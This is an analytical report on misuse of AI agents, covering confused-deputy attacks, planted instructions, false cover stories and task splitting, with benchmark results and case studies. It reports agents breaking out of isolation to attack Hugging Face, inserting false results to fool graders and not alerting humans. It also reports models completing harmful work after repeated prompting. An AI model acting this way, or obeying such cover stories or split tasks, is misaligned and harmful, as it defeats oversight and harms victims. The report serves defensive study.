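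Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the company and another from the customer, and no way to specify which it was using. Programming it to reject the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write in that directory were legitimate.

His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted output somewhere else would have to supply a capability for that place. He would not have one for the billing file, so the compiler would not need to judge anyone's intentions.

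*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same failure for AI agents. An agent is a confused deputy if, while working for a user, it uses a resource that it has permission to use but the user does not. In the paper's example, an employee who cannot open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent uses its own permissions to look them up and answer.

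Agents are harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons: an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, its authority may pass through several people and programs, and the hostile request can arrive inside an email or a document. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the user allowed it only to read. The payment service then receives valid credentials and cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

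*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), applies Hardy's idea to language models. It recommends thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology does not distinguish between instructions and data. Hardy's programmers knew which part of their code wrote statistics and which wrote the customer's output, whereas a model receives everything as one text. The Record reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing both the risk and the damage, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

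The software around the model can still enforce limits that the model cannot. For example, it can give a session only the permissions that the current task needs, so that a misled agent has little to misuse. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends access that is narrow, temporary, auditable and revocable. It also recommends that the software ask the user to confirm the actual effect of an important action beforehand, such as sending a particular attachment to particular people, because a bare "continue?" gives the user too little information. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling agents' authority when they pass work to one another, cites research suggesting that access control alone may not be enough.

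Limits on access protected the Manhattan Project in much the same way. A calutron operator at Oak Ridge could have revealed little, whatever she believed and whoever approached her. The confused-deputy view therefore seems the better guide to planted instructions, and an organisation should limit its AI agents' access before worrying about their loyalty.

It explains less when the operator is the agent's own user. A man who falsely claims to own a network and asks an agent to test it is not borrowing the agent's authority, because neither of them has permission to enter the network. Neither pair is therefore in R, and the provider often has no list of who owns which network. Splitting raises a different problem, because an operator may have every right to request each part. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on what the agent infers from the text it receives. An experiment could distinguish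 between the two views by holding an agent's permissions fixed and changing only the cover story. If the agent's behaviour changed with the story, permissions alone would not explain it, although tighter permissions would still limit the damage.

### Do isolated agents stay isolated?

A cell protects the rest of a network only if its members have no contact with other cells. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit flaws in software, and meant to keep the agents completely separate. But many contacted one another, and some went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

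Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that the agents all installed software through the same internal service, where each could see traces of the others' activity. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, left a request for help there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

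No operator had told the agents to do this. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so many agents looked for ways to cheat. Their written reasoning shows that most joined the attack to learn how the test scored them. They expected a grader to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not using one. The weak point was a shared supply service, as it was for the wartime networks in Paris that all used Henri Déricourt's flights.

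The message board also let agents retain much of what they would otherwise have lost between sessions. The agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the newer agent then assigned work to many others. OpenAI had already wiped an earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the service after an outage, and agents in the next set of runs had started again by 8 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected communication to May. An operator who assumes that separate sessions share no information could therefore be wrong, and so could a company that relies on separation as a safeguard.

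The agents' reasoning fits the sixth prediction fairly well. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one called it malicious and did not take part. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. One noted that there was no user to notify, and another decided that reporting was not its task. Even agents that remarked on the lack of a way to report did not look for one, so providing a channel might not have been enough.

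The attack on Hugging Face also shows a limit to the provider's main advantage. The agents were running on OpenAI's own systems, yet Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know they were attacking Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, mostly on AI agents that read the transcripts for them and sometimes made mistakes. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained false results that the agents under review had inserted while testing ways to fool the grader. These tests were small and easy to spot, but they show that a log may not accurately record what an agent did.

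OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to all of this, and one denied that the work was independent in any sense. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The limits mainly suggest that the investigation may have missed things. They cast little doubt on the finding that the agents communicated, because the messages survive. Even one of the investigators had expected something much smaller, a few agents breaking out separately, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

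It is less certain how far the finding extends to misuse by outsiders. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and all of them worked inside one company's systems. Sessions that an operator starts from separate customer accounts may have no shared place to leave messages. But Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents.

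Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI plans to restrict internet access, isolate its test environments better, monitor more of the agents' written reasoning and escalate incidents faster. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. To post on the message board, for example, an agent needed only permission to install software, which OpenAI had given it for legitimate work.

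## Experiments with split tasks, 2023–2026

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a provider that checks a model's answers one at a time cannot rule out that they combine into something harmful. If the user requests each harmless-looking piece in a separate session, the check passes them all, because it has no access to the other pieces or to how they fit together. The provider could forbid the pieces too, but ordinary customers need most of them. A footnote traces the idea to Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots could not knowingly harm anyone but could each carry out an innocent-looking part of a poisoning.

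Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged that splitting works only if the user already knows how the pieces fit together. In the extreme case the pieces are letters of the alphabet, and somebody who can arrange them into a dangerous text has learned nothing from the model. The argument therefore proves that no check on single answers is complete, but not that real operators gain much from splitting. Glukhov and colleagues recommended methods from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring. A follow-up, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), concluded that any proper defence will make models less useful to innocent people.

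Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, measured what an operator gains by combining a leading model, which could do difficult work but refused harmful requests, with a weaker one that seldom refused but often lacked the ability. In one test the goal was to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of program and flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 percent of the time, while neither managed more than about 3 percent alone. Dividing the task but giving both parts to the same model helped little, so the gain came from combining the models. Some other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24 percent of the time alone and 50 percent with Claude 3 Opus. These models are now old, and another model, GPT-4, judged the results.

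In this experiment, Claude's developer would have logged ordinary programming work, and the harmful part would have run on a downloaded model with no logs. Linking every session at one provider would therefore not reveal the plan, just as neither British supplier of the Iraqi supergun could have found the other's orders in its own files.

### Whole tasks and split tasks

The most direct test of task splitting with agents is DecompBench, which Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, each a diagram in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Software filled in the outlines with actions available in a simulated workplace with databases, code storage, shared files and a chat service. A language model then turned the results into 253 written tasks in eight categories, including data theft, sabotage and harassment. Nearly half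 the tasks fall under financial crime or tampering with audit records. A language model also split each task into three to nine parts, with an average of six.

Each agent received every task both whole and split. A whole task was a single request that stated the harmful objective. For a split task, the agent received the parts in order, and the researchers cleared its conversation history after each one, as if the parts came from different accounts. Only the changes it had made in the workplace carried over. A task counted as a full success if the workplace passed every check at the end, and as a refusal if the agent declined the whole task or any part of it. Three-quarters of the checks followed fixed rules. GPT-4o judged the rest, and its judgments matched a human's on 91 percent of a sample.

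| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Full success, whole | Full success, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

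Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3 and 96.4 percent of the whole tasks but only 5.5 to 16.6 percent of the split ones. Splitting the tasks raised their rate of full success from at most 2.8 percent to between 42.7 and 68.3 percent. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small model that anyone can download, refused fewer than a quarter of the whole tasks and completed some of them. Splitting doubled its success rate, but it still had the lowest rate on the split tasks because it was less capable. Kothamasu and colleagues also tested an older small model with its refusal training removed. It refused none of the whole tasks but completed none of them, so an operator needs a model that is capable as well as one that does not refuse.

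The fall in refusals confirms half of prediction 2. The other half, that splitting adds failures of execution, is more doubtful. Depending on the agent, between 67.9 and 97.2 percent of the split tasks that fell short of full success did so because the agent could not do the work, and the rest because it refused. But the whole tasks were difficult too, so these figures do not show that splitting caused the failures. Qwen3-Coder-30B allows the best comparison, since it accepted most tasks in both forms. It completed about 21 percent of the whole tasks it accepted and 33 percent of the split ones. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks it refused may have been easier or harder than the others, but splitting seems, if anything, to have made the work easier.

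Some failures came from splitting the task. In one case GPT-5-mini completed the early parts but misread a reply, and every later part used the wrong value. If every part were equally likely to fail, GPT-5-mini's 68 percent success rate over an average of six parts would imply about a 94 percent chance of success on each part, and tasks with more parts would fail more often. Kothamasu and colleagues found no such trend, although the tasks also differed in other ways. In 57 percent of 198 failures by GPT-5-mini, the first error came in the last third of the parts. If the risk were constant, slightly more first errors would have come in the first third than in the last, so the final parts were probably harder.

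The researchers built every task to be divisible, which probably exaggerates how much splitting helps. They also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, a set of 365 tasks that other researchers had designed for a different purpose. On these tasks, splitting reduced GPT-5-mini's refusals only from 46 to 24 percent and raised its success rate from 33 to 49 percent. Assuming no refused task also counted as a success, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed about 70 percent of the whole tasks it accepted and 56 percent of the split ones, which is consistent with prediction 2. Qwen3-Coder-30B's rate rose instead, from 37 to 55 percent. Splitting therefore seems to harm execution only for some agents and tasks. *Magnet* (2026), which separates refusals from failures due to lost context, also reports that success across separate sessions varies substantially by model.

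The larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were less useful to the operator than the small models from the same companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. They refused split tasks more than twice as often and completed far fewer. Refusals explain about half of the difference in success for one company and less than half for the other. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of the runs and attribute the failures to overthinking. They ran each of the four larger models only once, but the success rates of the three small models varied by only a few percentage points over three runs, so gaps of 20 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

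The best evidence for prediction 3, that checks on single tasks miss most schemes, comes from a test by Kothamasu and colleagues. They gave all 1,522 parts, one at a time, to three guard models, which label text as safe or harmful. The guards labelled about 97 percent of the parts harmless. If the alarms were independent, a guard would flag at least one part of a six-part task about 17 percent of the time (1 − 0.97⁶) and miss the other 83 percent of schemes. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had set out to make each part look harmless. A sample of human judgements mostly agreed with the guards, so people who saw only one part would have done no better.

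DecompBench did not test whether combining the records of separate sessions would catch more split tasks. The high refusal rates for whole tasks show that the agents could usually recognise a plan when a single request described all of it. A combined record would be harder to interpret because it would contain six ordinary-looking requests and no statement of the aim. The test also used a simulated workplace, where nobody could notice a strange database entry and ask about it.

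### False purposes

Prediction 1 is that a request with a plausible false purpose gets more help than one that states its real purpose. Controlled tests support this for some models and some kinds of work, and contradict it for others.

The strongest support comes from computer security. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, asked eight models to look for weaknesses in websites that appeared to belong to governments, hospitals, power companies or transport systems. In the simplest tests, four of the models refused all or nearly all requests. In a more realistic set, which described the work as an authorised assessment with a defined scope, six of the eight refused 5 percent of requests or less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request in the first set and none in the second, while GPT-5.2 still refused 62 percent of them in the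 second. The two sets also used different web pages, so the claim of authorisation may not explain the whole change.

The researchers then asked the models why they had complied. Most answers cited the authorisation and scope in the request. In a third set, where the models only had to plan an assessment, 69 percent of the answers also mentioned a defensive purpose, which nobody had given them. A model can produce such an explanation afterwards even if it wasn't the real reason it complied. But if it was the reason, an operator may need to provide only part of a cover story, because the model will assume the rest.

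*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which four models attacked a test system under a similar claim of authorisation. Some refused at first, but all complied after the claim was repeated once. There were no runs without the claim, so the study shows that these models will carry out an attack under a cover story but not how much the story affected their willingness to do so.

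Claiming authority can also make a model more likely to refuse. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from students who were defending computer networks in an official competition. The models refused 21.8 percent of the requests that truthfully mentioned the student's authorisation or role and 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers reworded the first group to leave out the claim, refusals fell to 13.7 percent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) also found that four small models refused more harmless requests when the user claimed an authority the models could not verify. All of these models are old or small, so newer ones may react differently.

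An operator who finds a lie that works on one company's leading model cannot count on it working on another's. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set an attacking model against three defending models, 60 times each, in a scenario that relied on invented authority. The attacker succeeded 47 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro, once against GPT-5.4 and never against Claude Opus 4.6. In another scenario, where the defender had to protect a secret, Claude Opus 4.6 did worst, with the attacker succeeding 38 times. In a single case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent refused to forge the sender of an email, and kept refusing after several assurances that it was a harmless exercise.

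Some techniques that work on people also work on models without an elaborate story. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, found that classic persuasion principles such as authority and commitment raised GPT-4o-mini's compliance with objectionable requests from 33.3 to 72.0 percent. Persuasion raised compliance again in their more rigorous follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), which used three newer models and 126,000 conversations. Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is deceiving them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested agents in 87 matched pairs of scenarios. The agents exceeded their authority 23.5 percent of the time under ordinary pressures and 17.6 percent under malicious planted instructions.

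None of these studies isolates the stated purpose. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) came closest in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, where they rewrote requests for help with research fraud so that only one feature changed. Replacing an openly deceptive goal with an innocent one lowered refusals across eight models from 44.2 to 41 percent. Only 13 requests passed the checks for this comparison, and the likely range for the change runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so the effect could be zero. Adding the user's personal motive raised refusals from 55 to 63 percent. Prediction 1 therefore fails here, or at least is unsupported, although the study tested single written requests, not tasks for agents with tools.

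Meguimtsop and Acuna also asked the models, in separate sessions, whether helping would be misconduct. For the least explicit requests, the models said yes 91 percent of the time but refused only about a third when asked to do the work. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the models also called about a quarter of the legitimate requests misconduct. Still, it suggests that many failures to refuse have some cause other than missing information. These models could often have corrected a mistake about the purpose by thinking harder about the task, which a misled human contributor cannot do.

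When models had standing instructions to assess each request before answering, they refused 87 percent of all the improper requests, up from 58 percent, but also wrongly refused 6 percent of legitimate ones, up from 2 percent. The benefit varied widely by model. On the least explicit requests, DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate rose from 8.5 to 86 percent, but Llama 4 Maverick's rose only from 5.6 to 31.1 percent. The instructions would probably help less when a task is split well, because each request may then contain nothing improper.

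## AI agents used in real operations, 2025–2026

Researchers in the experiments knew exactly what text each agent had received, but outsiders looking at real operations usually learn only what the provider, the victim or a security firm chooses to publish. This makes it hard to tell whether an operator misled an agent or the agent complied with an openly harmful request.

An agent counts as misled here if the harmful purpose was hidden or falsified in the text of its session, so that a careful reader of that text could have thought the task legitimate. It counts as compliant if the harm was evident from the text and the agent did the work anyway. Only a misled agent resembles an unwitting person, while a compliant one is closer to Dylan Earl, who knew the purpose of the London warehouse fire.

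### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people who misuse AI). The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

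A human operator started each attack by entering a target. The group's own software then took Claude through the stages of the attack, tracked progress and collected the results. Claude divided the work into technical tasks for other copies of itself, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. According to Anthropic's full report, the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms that were testing defences, but according to its shorter summary, they told Claude that it worked for such a firm. Either cover story would have implied that the owners of the networks had agreed to the tests.

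Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved exploiting weaknesses and using stolen passwords, and decided what data to take. According to the summary, people made perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. On those figures, the operator supplied about 3 to 5 percent of the working time.

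None of this includes the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building it was the hardest part and that people had to do it. He thinks the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without the framework.

Claude was also unreliable. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The former intelligence officers who advise treating AI like a human source were concerned for honest users, but operators evidently have the same problem.

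The cover story worked on the agent for a time, but Anthropic could see how much the group was doing, and it writes that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Its investigators spent the next ten days tracing the campaign with Claude's help, closing accounts as they found them and informing the affected organisations and the authorities. By then the group had apparently given other teams access to some of the networks, and closing accounts at Anthropic could not revoke that access.

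On this evidence, the operators did mislead Claude at the start. It is less clear whether they were still misleading it in the later stages, because Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value and created a hidden account for future access. A company that pays for a security test wants to know whether an intruder could reach its secrets and has little use for a ranking of them. A human contractor with those instructions would have had good reason to doubt the operators' story. Only the transcripts could show how much of the story and the stolen data each copy of Claude had in its input, and Anthropic has not published them.

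### What outsiders could check

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can use to look for the same intruder in their own systems. He also said that the group's techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. BleepingComputer, in an article in the AI Incident Database, reported that Anthropic had not answered its requests for technical information. Klein replied in CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has agreements, but had not wanted to make them public.

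Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, found many people in the security industry underwhelmed and unsure what AI had actually done. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. The organisation MITRE has since added the campaign to its standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The entry includes the split tasks and the false personas, but it appears to rest on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

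Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also questions what the automation gained if only a few of 30 attacks succeeded. As with disposable recruits in Europe, the operator can tolerate many failures because each attempt takes only a few minutes of his time. That saving in time doesn't show that Claude did better than ordinary hacking tools would have.

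Klein linked the group to China partly by its choice of targets, its overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, and its working hours of nine to six with weekends off. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Later evidence makes her theory less likely, and the hackers may simply have found the model useful. In 2026, Anthropic found Chinese security offices using Claude for routine paperwork, which would be an unlikely way to send Washington a message.

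The missing evidence also affects the comparison with people. After the CIA's fronts collapsed, nearly everyone involved had a reason to deny having known. A provider has a similar reason to say that someone deceived its model, since it would otherwise have to admit that the model did what an intruder openly asked. Anthropic's later admissions that Claude sometimes complied with open requests are more credible because they are unflattering.

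### How the method spread

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and lists technical indicators for many of them. The cases are the most notable ones, so they do not represent typical misuse. Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One reason is that anyone can now download a framework that does much of what GTG-1002's operators had to build.

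GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha, China, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was being interviewed for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group's lead AI agent split the work of exploring networks among many other agents running in parallel. Saved files carried target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions from one session to the next. Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule, whether or not anyone was at the keyboard, and collected public material, including American military contract notices.

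Like the copy of Claude that divided up GTG-1002's attacks, the lead agent had much more of the plan in its input than the agents below it. Those agents were in the position of compartmentalised workers. Anthropic mentions no cover story for the lead agent or the agents below it.

Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work, and the affiliates often did not understand the networks they were stealing from. They knew the purpose of the operation but could not have carried it out themselves. This differs from Oak Ridge, where the designers understood the whole process and the women who operated the controls did not know its purpose.

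In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker acting alone for a political cause broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* stresses Anthropic's conclusion that the sophistication of an attack no longer shows who is behind it. But people still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results, and Anthropic notes that a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

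Other reports from 2026 also describe agents doing much of the work in attacks. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to breach 14 companies and who left serious flaws in his own work. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a criminal who used a team of agents. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for its cloud credentials, and that related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

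The dataset *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) contains 289 published reports of attacks from January 2023 to mid-November 2026. AI carried out attack work itself, rather than advising or writing text for a person, in none of the 27 attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16 percent) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45 percent). The compilers grade about half of the cases as confirmed, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. They warn that the figures cover only attacks that people noticed and wrote up, so growing interest in the subject may explain part of the rise.

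*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the operator posed, Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

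About 80 percent of the operators misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 69 percent used Claude to develop malicious software or other tools. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used Claude to move between machines inside a network, so most operators still used it mainly to prepare attacks. Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. Yet it used 30 known techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk operators and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, accounting for about 7 percent of the variation. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out for how it linked its techniques. A list of its requests would not have revealed this, just as separate orders for steel tubes did not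 reveal a gun. The study does not measure how common cover stories are, because the score does not record whether the operator misled Claude.

### Stolen keys

An access key, or API key, is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use a provider's models. The provider bills the key's owner and records the activity under the owner's name. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell the key, use the models at the owner's expense, and hide who is using them.

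The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, and the requests blended in with those of the real owners. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The thieves in these cases took the keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic.

The owner of a stolen key is in a similar position to the scholars whom the International Burke Institute listed as its experts, but the deception is harder to check because the provider receives a valid key that belongs to a real customer. That customer may notice nothing until the bill arrives.

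A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold what they said was cheap access to Claude. Buyers got a different model, along with software that stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. The buyers installed this software themselves, so they unwittingly supplied their identities while trying to save money.

A hidden go-between can also expose the people who use it. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. One of them, who Anthropic believes was probably connected with the Chinese army, submitted surveillance camera data about a single person. Because Moonshot was acting as a cut-out, that data reached an American company that could read it.

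### Planted instructions

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had previously robbed hotel booking and financial platforms, and then targeted a company that sold AI services and ran an automated system for testing them. GTG-50020 planted instructions in material that the system processed, and the system handed over the credentials it held, including working keys for several AI providers. The criminal did not need their own agent to get these first keys, which they then used to continue attacking the same company and others.

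GTG-50020 then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. It was seeking access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach the model failed.

In this case, the criminal used somebody else's agent as an unwitting helper, and the company was unwitting too. The criminal didn't need to invent a respectable customer to pass a provider's checks, because the agent already had a legitimate owner and permission to use the keys. This is another example of the confused deputy problem.

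Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demonstrated the same weakness in agents used for defence. When agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models checked untrusted software for security problems, instructions hidden in the software caused the agents to run an attacker's code on the user's own computer. Milanov and Khlaaf advise against using such agents for cyber defence or national security at all, which goes further than the advice of Britain's NCSC. Their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

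### Misled or compliant?

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude to break into Mexican public bodies. *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (Expert Insights, 2026) describes an investigation by the firm Gambit Security and reports at least nine victims and 195 million stolen records. SC Media reports that the tax authority and the electoral institute deny any breach of their systems.

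The attacker's cover story was a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* adds that Claude refused to delete logs or hide traces. A real bug hunter wants the owner to know what he found, so requests to do so should have discredited the story. But the attacker persisted with more than 1,000 prompts, and Claude, misled at first, became at least partly compliant, eventually carrying out thousands of commands while still refusing some.

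Many of the other cases are just as mixed.

| Operation | What the agent received | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A false story of defensive testing, and tasks without their context | Misled, less clearly in the later stages |
| Mexican government breach | A false story of bug hunting, then requests to hide traces | Misled, then partly compliant |
| Rocket guidance software, Yemen | Engineering tasks with the product hidden | Misled |
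| Phishing and spyware, Iran | Harmless-looking web design, but also work on spyware | Both |
| Dating apps, China | Instructions like those of an ordinary role-play product | Mostly misled |
| Buying for Russian defence customers | Routine letters to suppliers, but also memos on evading trade controls | Both |
| Police and state security reports, China | The true purpose | Compliant |
| Telephone surveillance, Mali | A request to remove the warrant requirement | Compliant |
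| GTG-10007 | No cover story that Anthropic mentions | Probably compliant |
| Agents attacked by GTG-50020 | Planted instructions | Misled by an outsider |

The group in northern Yemen came closest to compartmentalising its work among copies of Claude. One copy wrote guidance software, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

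The dating apps used Claude to operate over 4,700 invented personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company told users that everyone they met on the apps was human. No single conversation showed how the business made its money. In a few sampled cases, though, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, including when users revealed serious illness or distress, but still replied in character. A person who recognised the same harm and carried on would no longer count as unwitting.

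In the Russian case, a procurement manager had Claude write requests for quotations that individually looked ordinary. He also had it draft briefings for his director that openly described the purchases as a way around European controls. Like the operators of Dark Clark, he told the AI much more than he told the people he was deceiving.

Chinese state security officials gave Claude the role of an intelligence analyst serving the state, and the work really was for the state, so the role was not a cover story. In a related case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Anthropic admits that in another related case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

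In an operation to manipulate Malaysian elections, Claude refused some work after identifying a document as material for political defamation. The operator then negotiated blander wording and carried on. Unlike a person, an AI agent can forget what it has learned about a job's purpose if the operator opens a new session and leaves out the earlier exchange. The operator can then mislead the agent again about work it has just refused.

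AI agents may also have more information about an operation than the people they help to deceive. One Chinese operator, who knew no Arabic, wanted paid informants in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and played the role of an expert checking whether the deception was convincing. It declined several requests for covert interrogation. Claude had been given far more information about the operation than the Syrians who received the messages.

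The user may also be unwitting. In its account of biological research, Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them assumed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real aim only when they were promoted into an inner circle. Anthropic suggests that some scientists who use Claude today may be equally uninformed. If so, a user could answer the agent's questions honestly and still be unable to tell it the work's real purpose.

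### Three predictions against the record

The cases moderately support prediction 1, that an agent helps more often when the operator gives a plausible false purpose. The number of cover stories is weak evidence, because published cases rarely include operators whose stories failed. Contrasts within a single operation are better evidence. In the Iranian phishing case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, and Anthropic concedes that its safeguards worked less well when the operator split up the work. In another Iranian operation, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but accepted many for surveillance software. However, both operators seem to have omitted their purpose more often than they lied about it, so these contrasts also fit prediction 2, on task splitting. The Chinese and Malian cases show that some operators needed no cover story.

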